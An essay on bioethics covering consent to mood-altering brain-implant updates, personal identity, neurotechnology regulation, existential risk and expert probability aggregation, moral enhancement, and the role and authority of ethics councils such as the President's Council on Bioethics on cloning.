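Ordinary medical practice would follow Anna's June decision, since a competent adult's present decision overrides her past ones. People do change their minds, and it would be disrespectful to tell Anna that her considered view doesn't count because she used to hold another. But a manufacturer that followed this rule could get consent to almost anything by first sending an update that made its customers more agreeable.

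If Anna's January judgement counts instead, that method fails. Her refusal would work like an advance directive, which sets out a person's wishes for medical care in case she later loses the capacity to decide, but Anna hasn't lost that capacity. Her January judgement may also have been the worse one, since depression distorts judgement too, and treatment for it is supposed to change how a patient sees her life. A rule that always trusted the person before the intervention would let a depressed patient refuse recovery because she felt hopeless.

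A compromise would be to reverse the March update and ask her again. Doctors did something similar in a case reported in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel neurotechnologies* (2013). Deep brain stimulation allowed a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease to move well, but after three years it had made him manic, with chaotic behaviour and serious debts. When doctors changed the settings, his insight returned but so did his physical disability, and they found no setting that avoided both problems. While competent, he chose the stimulation, although it meant being committed to a psychiatric hospital.

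His choice is persuasive because he was competent in only one of the two states, so it was clear which answer to trust. Anna is competent in both. If she refuses the feature with the update reversed and accepts it with the update restored, the doctors have confirmed that the update changes her answer, but they still have to decide between the two answers. Reversing the update can also bring back symptoms, and a brain that has adapted for months may not return to its condition in January.

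It seems better to ask how Anna's view changed. If the manufacturer told her before March that the update might alter her mood and what she wanted, and she agreed, the change is partly her own doing and her June answer should be respected as usual. If the update arrived as routine maintenance, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to rely on a preference it produced without her permission. It would have to offer to reverse the update, explain what had happened and have someone independent ask her again. This also explains why it matters less when a friend or a book changes someone's mind. The person can examine the friend's reasons and reject them, and the friend usually isn't selling anything.

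This answer has two weaknesses. Anna may be unable to imagine what it will be like to want different things, so her permission in March is less informed than it looks. The change may also come in steps too small to require new consent. Suppose a rule requires fresh consent for any update that shifts users by more than five points on a mood questionnaire. Twelve monthly updates of two points each would shift Anna by 24 points without triggering the rule. An ethics body that adopted this approach should therefore require each update to be compared with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous version.

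### Whether the same person remains

So far the example assumes that Anna in June is the same person as Anna in January. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), argues that people who merged with AI might not survive the process. She criticizes a theory, popular among enthusiasts for merging, that a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs and dispositions. If the theory is right, replacing enough of the pattern ends the person. Radical enhancement would replace much of it, so someone who hopes to become superintelligent might instead be replaced by someone else. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness might leave no experience at all.

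An obvious objection to Schneider's argument is that it would also imply that people don't survive growing up, since a woman of fifty shares few beliefs or dispositions with the child she was at five. Defenders of the pattern theory, following Derek Parfit, answer that survival requires a chain of overlapping stages, and that the first and last need not resemble each other. On that version, a person could also survive gradual merging with AI. If each monthly update replaced a random tenth of Anna's dispositions, each version of her would share nine-tenths with the one before, although only 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the originals would remain after a year. Schneider can correctly reply that nobody has a convincing account of how large or fast a survivable step can be, but her conclusion is then a warning about an unknown risk.

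Other philosophers reject the pattern theory. Some hold that a person is a living human organism, so an implant would not end her existence unless it killed that organism. Parfit himself thought that identity matters less than people suppose, and that we should care instead about whether enough of our mental life continues.

Schneider's argument is strongest against permanently replacing brain tissue and has little force against an adjustable stimulator. It also gives an ethics body no reason to prefer Anna's January refusal. If Anna were a different person by June, the refusal would be someone else's, and it is unclear why it should bind her. Without settling the metaphysics, an advisory body can usefully ask whether a particular device might remove things whose loss would matter on any of these theories, such as a person's attachment to her children or her ability to be dissatisfied.

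### What advisory bodies and governments have done

The Nuffield Council's 2013 framework starts from a duty to help people with serious brain disorders and a duty to be cautious because so little is known about how the brain works. The Council then considers five interests: safety, autonomy, privacy, equity and trust. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act for reasons that we identify with and endorse, and it holds that relying on an interface does not in itself reduce autonomy. It also does not treat every change of personality as a harm, because such a change may be the purpose of psychiatric treatment.

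This is a sensible basis for Anna's first decision to have an implant. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also recommended that providers of invasive treatments be required to offer independent counselling before consent. But counselling before surgery doesn't cover an update that arrives afterwards. The Council's definition of autonomy can't show what is wrong with Anna's June reasons either, because she endorses them.

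On 27 July 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) announced a project on brain-computer interfaces and their convergence with AI and quantum computing. The project, under a working group chaired by the sociologist Martyn Pickersgill, will revisit the Council's 2013 framework and look at uses outside healthcare.

In 2019, governments adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* defines cognitive liberty as "the right to mental self-determination" and asks governments and companies to prevent anyone from manipulating brain states to influence people's decisions. It also says that advisory bodies should have the expertise and foresight to deal with new questions. It covers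 only neurotechnology for health, though it uses the World Health Organization's broad definition of health. Its wording on consent singles out people with limited capacity to decide, and Anna isn't one of them. According to the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit*, 39 countries have adhered to the Recommendation, which is not legally binding.

UNESCO's member states went into much more detail in the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which they adopted in November 2025. It covers consumer products, workplaces and schools as well as medicine. In a January 2026 summary, three national commissions for UNESCO highlighted the rules that employers may use neurotechnology only with workers' active agreement and that healthy children should not receive it to improve their performance. Under the Recommendation, states should also address the ethical problems of "closed-loop environments",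 in which a system responds to a user's neural signals and so influences the signals that follow.

Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's analysis, notes that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. It also says states should restrict the use of neural data for "nudging" and prohibit enhancements that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Anna doesn't want to stop, so the right to stop is less relevant to her than the limits on nudging and on changes to identity. Those limits are also harder to apply, because someone has to decide when a change of mood becomes a change of identity. UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each state writes into law.

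Chile had already amended its constitution. *Law No. 21.383* (Official Journal of the Republic of Chile, 2021) requires scientific and technological development to respect "physical and mental integrity" and instructs legislators to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Unlike the two Recommendations, the amendment is binding, but it is only two sentences long and leaves the conditions and restrictions to ordinary legislation. Anna could argue that an undisclosed update violated her mental integrity, but the manufacturer would answer that she is happier and has no complaint.

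### Between the regulators

If Anna lived in the European Union, her March update would concern at least three kinds of regulator, but each could do its job properly and still leave the main question unanswered.

| Question | Who would deal with it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the new stimulation cause seizures or mania? | Medical-device regulator | Whether becoming easier to please counts as a side effect |
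| May the manufacturer keep and use recordings of her brain activity? | Data-protection authority | What lawful use of the data does to her preferences |
| Does the software manipulate her? | AI regulator | Influence that leaves her content and apparently unharmed |
| Does her June acceptance count as consent? | Nobody in particular | Which state of mind should have authority |

The AI regulator seems best placed to handle the last question. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A customer who pays for a feature she enjoys may not have suffered such harm. Data-protection law lets her withdraw her consent to the use of her data, but she doesn't want to.

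Device rules also handle gradual change poorly. In its 2013 report the Nuffield Council described "predicate creep" in the United States, where a manufacturer can get a lower-risk device cleared by showing that it resembles one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. Each step is small, as with Anna's monthly updates, but the last device may differ considerably from the first. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, want the Union to adopt a comprehensive ethical and legal framework for these devices. Such a framework could make somebody responsible for the missing question, but whoever writes it would still have to choose between the answers to Anna's case.

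Commercial plans make the gap more pressing. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports that the whole round was about $250 million and valued the company at roughly $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging "biological and artificial intelligence" and says interfaces are meant to give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI, so the intended market extends well beyond patients. According to Bowden's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (2026), Merge Labs says it will connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and without invasive surgery.

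A company with a stake in both the interface and the AI system it connects to would profit if users came to want more of each, and it would control the updates that might affect whether they did. That incentive is a reason for concern, even though nothing in these plans involves changing anyone's mood and a company can announce a mission long before it has a product. A surgical patient at least meets a doctor who can ask what she wants. In 2013 the Nuffield Council recommended independent counselling for invasive treatments, so a healthy customer who bought a non-surgical interface would not have been offered it.

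## Existential risk as a subject for ethics bodies

Bioethics was concerned with human survival from the start. In *Bioethics, the Science of Survival*, Potter (1970) wanted the new discipline to combine biological knowledge with human values and suggest public policies for surviving the coming decades. It is unclear how well commissions set up to address medical questions could handle the question of human survival.

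### What Potter proposed

Potter thought humanity lacked a land ethic, a population ethic, a consumption ethic and an international ethic, among others. In his December 1970 talk, *Disorder as a Built-in Component of Biological Systems*, he defined survival as mankind continuing in a form that could preserve and pass on the knowledge of the past. He would have counted a return to primitive life without written records as a failure, so his concern largely overlapped with the modern idea of existential risk.

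The word "bioethics" acquired its medical meaning almost at once. In 1971 Georgetown University opened an institute for human reproduction and bioethics, whose scholars concentrated on the dilemmas of medicine. The Tuskegee scandal reinforced this focus, because it had identifiable victims and involved researchers whom Congress could regulate. The United States had already set up the Environmental Protection Agency in December 1970 to deal with pollution, so politicians who shared Potter's worries about the environment could consult that agency instead of a bioethics commission.

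Potter, who named bioethics, made several proposals in *Biocybernetics and Survival*, an article adapted from two chapters of his 1971 book. Small interdisciplinary groups would treat local problems as laboratories, try out solutions and revise them in response to an informed electorate. Scientists would monitor "survival parameters" worldwide to find out whether humanity was winning or losing. Individuals would adopt a creed of five commitments, including an obligation to future generations. In the December talk, Potter added taxes to discourage conspicuous consumption, ethical guidelines for international agreements, and guidelines on the use of behavioural science that would "evolve into law". He describes something closer to a scientific monitoring service that reports to voters and legislators, and neither text proposes a standing ethics council.

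Potter's values may have been sound, but they did not make him a good forecaster. He warned that Americans would have to revise their values drastically to survive the next thirty years. He also wrote that the rate of population growth was still increasing, but demographers now date its peak to the 1960s.

He modelled his monitoring on feedback, as in the governor that measures a steam engine's speed and corrects it. Feedback works for problems like smog or a pesticide in the food chain, because they get worse over years and people can see whether a remedy is working. It is much less useful against an engineered virus that could kill everyone the first time it escaped.

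### How existential risks differ from other hazards

Congress learned from the Tuskegee syphilis study, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. People can still learn from near misses and smaller accidents, such as the escape of a milder virus, but only if these resemble the worst case closely enough.

Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, use asteroids to show that two physically similar hazards can differ greatly in moral terms. An asteroid 2 kilometres across would devastate a continent and change the climate, but leave the planet habitable. One 20 kilometres across would certainly destroy humanity. An astronomer can place both on a single scale, but they think that for moral philosophy the two differ as much as a common cold and death.

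The moral difference between near-extinction and extinction depends largely on people who have not been born. Suppose one catastrophe kills 7.9 billion of the world's 8 billion people and another kills all of them. The second causes 100 million more deaths, a small increase on 7.9 billion. But 100 million survivors could have children and rebuild, while extinction would prevent every later generation. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in 1984 and thought that going from near-extinction to extinction would be a greater loss than the near-extinction itself.

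Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) object in *AI and the falling sky* that people who never exist are not wronged by never existing. They are right about this, but an act can make the world worse without wronging any particular person. Even someone who gives future people no weight has reason to prevent the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today.

The probabilities are also in dispute. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past accidents, but there is no comparable record for human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a history in which they survived. Jecker and colleagues quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that there are no actuarial statistics for AI catastrophe like those for asteroid strikes. A government that wants a number has to ask experts for their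 judgement, and their answers may differ widely.

### Three experts and one number

Suppose a government asks its ethics commission whether to allow a line of virus research. Three experts estimate the probability that the research will cause human extinction this century at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The commission wants to put a single figure in its report.

It could take the ordinary mean, which adds the three estimates and divides by three. It could take the median, which is the estimate in the middle. Or it could take the geometric mean, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root:

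∛(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0046, or about 0.46%.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 3.7% | about 294 million |
| Median | 1% | 80 million |
| Geometric mean | about 0.46% | about 37 million |

The number of expected deaths is the probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. It is a way to compare risks, not a forecast, because the research would either cause no extinction or kill everyone.

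Whether the choice of rule matters depends on the decision the government faces. Suppose it would pay up to €100,000 to save a life, and a safety programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If the programme costs €100 billion, each expected life saved costs about €3,400 using the mean, €12,500 using the median and €27,000 using the geometric mean, so the government should go ahead whichever rule it uses. If the programme costs €1 trillion, the figures are about €34,000, €125,000 and €269,000, so it should go ahead only if it uses the mean.

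The rules for combining estimates are also sensitive to different experts. If the most worried expert raises her estimate from 10% to 30%, the mean rises to about 10.3%, while the median stays at 1% and the geometric mean rises only to about 0.67%. If the least worried expert lowers his from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean barely changes but the geometric mean falls to 0.1%. If he estimated zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other experts estimated.

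A weather service could choose between such rules by testing them on thousands of past days, but there is no such record for extinction. The commission could still ask which expert has judged laboratory accidents well before, or whether two experts relied on the same study. After it has used this evidence, the choice looks technical but depends on a value judgement about which mistake is worse. Members who most fear ignoring a real danger have a reason to prefer the mean, and those who most fear giving up valuable research over a false alarm have a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

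There is no neutral way to combine estimates of 10%, 1% and 0.01% into one belief, so the commission can't just report what it honestly believes and leave caution to the politicians. It would do better to publish all three estimates with the experts' reasons and show how its recommendation changes with the rule used to combine them. A body that works by consensus may find this hard.

The moral choice of whether to count people who have not been born has an even larger effect. If the commission adds 800 billion future people to the 8 billion alive now, and counts lives that never begin as losses equal to deaths, every figure for expected deaths becomes 101 times as large. Choosing between the mean and the geometric mean changes the result by a factor of only about eight.

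### Whether bioethicists should take it up

Rakić and Ćirković think existential risk is central to moral philosophy in general and to bioethics in particular, because an existential catastrophe would destroy everything of value that humanity has created and everything its descendants could create. They argue that any theory that judges acts by their consequences must therefore impose a strong duty to prevent such a catastrophe, since the value of future generations could far exceed all the value in history so far.

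A critic can accept the duty and still question the last step. A bioethics commission has little to tell astronomers who look for asteroids that could end humanity, for example. The case for consulting one is stronger when the danger comes from biology or the remedy would use human bodies. Arthur Caplan, an American bioethicist, gives a good example in an abstract published for a 2026 conference by the Center for the Study of Bioethics, a research centre in Belgrade. Research ethics developed in response to the abuse of prisoners and patients, so it tolerates very little risk to individual subjects. Caplan thinks that existential risks require a reform, and that people should have the right to take greater risks, including in challenge studies, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Whether he is right is a bioethical question, and the answer could affect how soon a vaccine arrives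 in a pandemic.

Public attention is limited, and Jecker and colleagues worry that headlines about AI causing extinction draw it away from harm that AI systems are already doing. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. About 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access, so the data that companies use to build AI systems may leave them out. Jecker and colleagues also note that many of the loudest warnings come from leaders of technology companies, who have a financial interest in AI. They think it inconsistent to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to become existential. They conclude that ethicists should take existential risk seriously alongside these other problems.

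Jecker and colleagues offer thin evidence for their empirical claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from ordinary harms. To show that ordinary harms trouble many people, they cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists by the journal *Nature*, in which 69% feared that AI tools would encourage reliance on patterns without understanding and 58% feared that the tools would entrench bias. The poll is equally good evidence that talk of extinction, which was at its height that year, had not stopped scientists from worrying about bias. The financial interests of technology leaders are a reason to check their warnings, but self-interested warnings can still be true. A government could also respond to the charge of inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons and no less about AI.

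For a national ethics committee, however, one report on extinction could take up half of a typical year's output, leaving less time for other subjects. A committee this small should probably take up existential risk only when it has something to add, as it might on challenge studies. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, suggests another test in an abstract published by the Center for the Study of Bioethics. He distinguishes "charismatic" threats, such as the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films, from uncharismatic ones such as climate change, and thinks the charismatic ones take up too much of people's limited capacity for worry. A committee could check that it has chosen a threat for its importance rather than its charisma.

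### Moral enhancement as a safeguard

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu trace the danger to human psychology. Their paper *On the prospects of longtermism* responds to their colleague William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the distant future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this difference in motives but think it is outweighed by how much easier it is to harm than to benefit. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill many people on any day, but hardly anyone could save as many.

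People favour themselves, their families and the near future, so they pursue benefits for those they love even when the side effects do greater harm to strangers. Technology increases the damage that both this partiality and plain mistakes can do. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement to safeguard its future, by biomedical means if these prove safe and effective.

Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) applies the argument to politics. If voters care mainly about people close to them, governments in liberal democracies will struggle to demand sacrifices for strangers and later generations. Rakić and Ćirković read the book as a criticism of liberalism that would allow the state to mandate enhancement. They also quote a 2008 article in which Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water",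 because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. According to Rakić and Ćirković, the two took no firm position on compulsion in their later work, and their 2024 article does not discuss it.

The premise about harm is convincing, but the car example also shows how societies deal with harm that is easy to cause. Millions of partial, unenhanced people drive through crowded cities every day, and almost none attack a crowd. Licences, traffic laws and bollards prevent much of the accidental and deliberate harm that remains. Persson and Savulescu could answer that a city survives one murderous driver, while humanity might not survive one person with a sufficiently deadly virus. That danger is a reason to control access to dangerous viruses, which would probably be quicker than changing everybody's character. No drug or implant is known to make people reliably more concerned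 about future generations.

Compulsion also faces a circularity. If voters are too short-sighted to accept a tax for the sake of their great-grandchildren, they seem unlikely to vote for compulsory treatment for the same purpose. A government could impose the treatment without their consent, but its ministers would also be unenhanced and might be just as short-sighted.

Rakić and Ćirković agree that humanity needs moral enhancement but insist that it be voluntary. They think that preventing existential risks requires strong global surveillance and coordination, because illegal laboratories are easy to hide and move. These measures reduce freedom and could lead to totalitarian rule, which they consider an existential harm in itself, though a lesser one than extinction. Voluntary enhancement is meant to avoid both extinction and totalitarian rule by leading people to think further ahead and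 respect others' liberty more.

The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that dangerous people can decline. Suppose one person in 100 million would release a deadly virus if he could, or 80 people in a world of 8 billion. Even if 99% of humanity volunteered for a perfectly effective treatment, all 80 might be among those who refuse, because the volunteers would not be a random sample. If they were, fewer than one of the 80 would remain dangerous on average. Voluntary enhancement could still help indirectly if it made voters more far-sighted and they supported better controls on laboratories. Rakić and Ćirković claim only that voluntary enhancement might significantly lower the risk.

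### Who decides what counts as moral improvement

Whether the treatment is voluntary or compulsory, somebody has to choose what it does. A drug might, for example, make a nurse care as much about people who will live in two hundred years as about the patients on her ward. Persson and Savulescu have reason to call this an improvement, since it removes a bias towards the near future. Jecker and colleagues describe an African ethic, ubuntu, that permits some partiality towards people who are close. On that view, the drug might damage a good nurse. Jecker and colleagues call it "incendiary" to suggest that people who put the present first are the ones in need of treatment. They also observe that giving everyone such a drug would only eliminate disagreement with its makers, not show that they were right about ethics.

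Political power makes the problem worse. In another abstract published by the Center for the Study of Bioethics, Daniel Lee, a researcher in Munich, uses the idea of a "pathocracy", a political system in which psychopaths rise to the top. Such rulers could strengthen their position by using compulsory enhancement to make the population obedient and prevent rivals from emerging. They would presumably exempt themselves, although they are the people the programme most needs to change.

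Democratic control would reduce this danger but leave another. Savulescu and Persson once imagined a "god machine" that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as she forms it. Rakić and Ćirković object that even an elected government in charge of such a machine would be deciding what its citizens may want. Persson and Savulescu chose education as a comparison because it also shapes what people want. But a pupil can grow up to reject what her teachers told her, whereas the machine would remove the wish before she could act on it.

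An ethics commission could help a parliament see these disagreements. It could also point out that taking a longer view may conflict with respecting liberty, since people who worry more about the distant future may support more surveillance. But it should not decide which values a compulsory drug would instil. If it did, a vote among fifteen appointed members would determine the conscience of a whole population, and later commissions would take evidence from people whom the first one had altered.

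### When enhancement is the cause of extinction

Enhancement could also cause human extinction, which moral enhancement is meant to prevent. Rueda's *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* describes how this might happen. Parents make heritable changes to their children's genes, and the changes accumulate over many generations until the altered population can no longer have children with unaltered people and is therefore a separate species. If everyone joins the new species, or the old one dies out, *Homo sapiens* is extinct, possibly without anyone having died prematurely.

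Rueda considers an argument that humanity has a duty to make way for posthumans. It extends Savulescu's view that parents should select the best children. The argument holds that if humanity is going to have descendants, it should have the best-off descendants it can. Posthumans might live longer, healthier and happier lives than people do, and if well-being matters equally whoever enjoys it, their happiness should count as much as human happiness.

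He rejects the duty for three reasons. First, many people would refuse to take part, so the transition would probably leave two unequal populations, with a risk of domination or violence. Second, the generations in between would bear burdens for beings who might never exist, since a nuclear war or an asteroid could end the project halfway. Third, people today may be planning for a happiness that posthumans would not want, just as a chimpanzee would be a poor judge of what makes a human life go well.

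Some invented numbers show how much the uncertainty matters. Let the value of a continued human future be 8 and that of a successful posthuman one 12, and let an attempt that fails halfway leave a damaged world worth 2. The attempt is worth making only if its probability of success *p* satisfies

12*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8,

which requires *p* to be above 60%. Nobody could responsibly claim so much confidence in a project that would last for many generations. A strict utilitarian might answer that the posthuman future could be worth 12,000 instead of 12, and then a tiny chance would be enough. Rueda's other two objections are more useful against her, because they question whether anyone is entitled to impose the transition and whether the happiness she promises is the kind that posthumans would value.

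His scenario also shows an ambiguity in the idea of existential risk. Rakić and Ćirković define it by the loss of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or of that life's potential. If a flourishing posthuman species replaced humans, that would not be a catastrophe on their definition, but it would be on one that counts human extinction. They recommend creating morally enhanced "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ours, and they expect such beings to feel a duty to the people who made them. If post-persons nevertheless decided to destroy ordinary humans, Rakić and Ćirković hold that the decision would be morally better than our wish to go on living, because post-persons make better moral judgements by definition. But a definition cannot guarantee that a laboratory would produce such beings, and if it produced merely clever and ruthless ones instead, humans would find out too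 late.

### What two conferences are worth as evidence

Bioethicists have also organised meetings on existential risk. The Center for the Study of Bioethics, the Hastings Center and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics planned a conference on existential threats for June 2024 in Budva, Montenegro, according to a note by Jecker and colleagues, who intended to present their article there. A similarly titled conference was due to follow in Paris on 11 and 12 June 2026. Its programme, the Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Existential Threats and Other Disasters* (2026), lists 51 talks. The speakers include Persson, Savulescu, Agar and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk.

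The two conferences are good evidence against the claim that bioethicists ignore the subject, but weaker evidence that the field has made it a priority. Forty of the Paris talks were scheduled to last ten minutes each, and many were about other subjects, such as euthanasia, asylum policy, or the use of ChatGPT to analyse interviews. Some speakers also used the vocabulary of existential risk loosely. One abstract published by the Center for the Study of Bioethics describes the sudden spread of remote clinical trials as an "existential risk" to the representativeness of research, a problem that may be serious but does not threaten human survival. Counting talks with "existential" in the title would exaggerate the interest in human extinction.

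The circle of people involved is also fairly small. Rakić was to open the Paris conference, and Ćirković listed the same Belgrade centre among his affiliations in 2016. More importantly, these people took part as scholars, and none of the four institutions that were to give opening remarks was a national ethics commission. The conferences show that there is expertise a commission could use, but not that any commission has used it or that a government has asked for it.

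### Which tasks ethics bodies can perform

If a government did ask, a commission would be well suited to clarifying the values at stake, as the example of the virus research suggests. Its members can work out whether to count people not yet born, how much surveillance of laboratories a free society should accept, and whether wrongly banning an experiment is less bad than wrongly permitting one. They can also ask what "the survival of humanity" means in a proposal, since it means different things in Rueda's scenario and in the plan for post-persons. The members would not need to agree, and a report that set out their disagreements would be more useful than one that hid them.

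The commission can't assess most of the facts itself. It would need virologists to explain how the virus might spread, engineers to estimate how often containment fails, and statisticians to judge how reliable the estimates are. For threats that affect every country, governments might want a permanent international panel like the IPCC. The commission should still examine the experts' work for moral choices that look technical, such as the decision to report a mean instead of a median.

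The commission also cannot represent the people at risk, since future generations cannot write to it or vote for anyone who appoints it. Specialists in existential risk are no more representative, as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have complained. The commission could take evidence from the public, which would inform its advice but not give it a mandate.

The decision belongs to a body with legal power, which could inspect the laboratory and close it. Such a body could also examine any evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Ethics commissions often work through open hearings and published reports, but a detailed account of how to make a virus more lethal could help someone do it. The commission would have to rely on a summary from people with access to the secret material, though it could insist that the summary list each expert's estimate separately.

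## Councils that deliberate and advise but do not regulate

A government cannot check moral advice against later events the way it can check virologists' account of how a virus spreads against the next outbreak. If a commission tells a minister to prohibit research that might end humanity, nothing that happens later will prove the advice right, and she may wonder why the opinion of fifteen appointed people should count for more than her own.

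### Whether anyone is a moral expert

For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers denied that their training gave them special authority on moral questions. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer opened *Moral Experts* (1972) by quoting two statements of this view, one of which calls it silly and presumptuous for a philosopher to pose as "the champion of virtue". Singer disagreed, arguing that philosophers learn to notice when a conclusion does not follow, they know the concepts that moral arguments use, and universities pay them to think about questions that most people have to fit in around a job. He thought it would be odd if none of this helped them reach better conclusions. In a lecture at Oxford, Singer (2024) describes a "startling change" in moral philosophy since he arrived there as a graduate student in 1969.

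His argument supports a limited kind of expertise. Training in argument improves the steps in people's reasoning more reliably than the premises they start from. If a hospital committee is about to reject a treatment as unnatural, a philosopher might ask whether the members also object to anaesthetics, and they would have to find a better reason or change their minds. But someone who starts from the premise that foreigners don't matter can reason flawlessly and still reach a dreadful conclusion.

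In a 2016 defence of moral philosophers (Oxford University Press), the author concedes that people who teach ethics seem to behave no better than anyone else, according to research by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. That matters less than it seems, since a cardiologist who smokes can still give good advice about smoking. The author also concedes that an ethicist's knowledge is harder to test than a chemist's. This is a more serious problem for a minister, who may have to choose between two ethicists who contradict each other.

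David Archard argues in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) that modern moral philosophers are not moral experts because they build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. The supposed experts therefore depend on the people they would advise. Archard rejects several other common reasons for doubting their expertise, including the extreme disagreement among philosophers. He allows that philosophers may have some expertise in developing common-sense precepts into a full set of judgements, but he thinks the values of autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want anyone to defer to them.

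In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute Archard's main argument. That argument does have a weakness, because some people can be experts even if everyone shares the same starting point. Everyone can count, but people still hire accountants. Archard's point about deference is harder to answer. A client doesn't mind who does the sum as long as the total is right, but a citizen may want to make up her own mind about abortion even if someone else would do it better.

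In *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, Davis notes that all four contributors to this dispute took moral expertise to include some authority to tell people what to do. A council can make the weaker claim that it supplies reasons. Suppose one council tells a minister only "Prohibit the research", another sends her an argument, and she then learns that the members of both took bribes. The first council's advice no longer gives her a reason to prohibit the research, but she can still check whether the argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows.

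Even the weaker claim requires some trust, since she would be wise to look for what the bribed members left out. She has to believe that the members looked for the best reasons on every side, though not that their verdict is correct. To earn this trust, a council needs members who disagree, and it needs to publish their disagreements.

### Agreement and disagreement over cloning

A deliberative council sets out reasons and disagreements and need not agree on one set of recommendations, as a consensus commission aims to do. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, finds a strong drive towards consensus in every American bioethics commission except the President's Council on Bioethics, which discussed enhancement in *Beyond Therapy*.

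George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001, in a televised speech that limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. His order allowed the Council to offer "a variety of views" instead of a single position, according to *In Qualified Praise of the Leon Kass Council On Bioethics* (Mitcham, 2006). Leon Kass, its first chair, wanted thoughtful people as members rather than professional bioethicists. At the first meeting, he led a discussion of a Nathaniel Hawthorne story in which a scientist kills his beautiful wife while trying to remove a small blemish. The Council went on to meet thirty-six times under two chairs, as one of its members recalls in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis.

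The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) deals with two uses of cloned human embryos. To make one, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from an existing person, so the embryo has almost the same genes as that person. A doctor could then transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus, or a researcher could extract its stem cells, which destroys it. Most people called these uses "reproductive" and "therapeutic" cloning, but the council's members chose "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research" because they thought the choice of words could decide how people answered the moral question.

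The members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. In animals, more than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy had failed to produce a live birth, and many of the young that survived were deformed or disabled. The members thought it would be wrong even to run the experiments needed to make the method safer, since children would bear the risk. They also worried that a cloned child would grow up being constantly compared with the original, that parents would see children as products, and that a father who cloned himself would be his son's genetic twin. Members differed in how much weight they gave each concern.

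The members could not agree on research. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium, seven wanted to permit the work under regulation, and the eighteenth abstained, according to Baptist Press. The two camps set out their moral cases in the first person instead of covering up the disagreement with what they called "a spurious consensus". Some of the ten held that the research could never be ethical, while others wanted to give the government time to create a system of regulation. Francis Fukuyama, one of the ten, later proposed a regulatory agency.

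Members could add signed statements, which show exactly where two people disagreed. The biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, one of the seven, thought it made no sense to use a moratorium to gather information that only the prohibited research could provide. Researchers wanted cells with the mutations behind particular diseases, and spare embryos from fertility clinics would not supply them. Rebecca Dresser, who backed the moratorium, replied in effect that work on spare embryos and animals might first show whether anyone needed cloned embryos.

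A senator who read both statements in the President's Council on Bioethics' appendix would learn that the members disagreed partly about what the substitutes could reveal. Scientists could help her with that question, even if nobody could settle for her whether an embryo deserves the protection owed to a child. If the council had published only a text that all eighteen members could sign, she might have learned only that the subject needed further study.

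### Rich and thin bioethics

In *A Rich Bioethics* (2010), the philosopher Adam Briggle praises the Council under Kass for taking a richer view of its task than earlier commissions did. In thin bioethics, people ask how best to secure ends they take for granted, such as free choice, benefit and fairness. Rich bioethics also involves asking which ends are worth pursuing.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1997 and the National Academy of Sciences in 2002 had both concluded that cloning a child would be unethical at that time because it was dangerous. Both called for further thought about the wider questions, but their own objection would no longer apply once the method became safe. The Council also asked what parents do to a healthy child when they choose all her genes in advance, a question that would remain even if cloning were safe.

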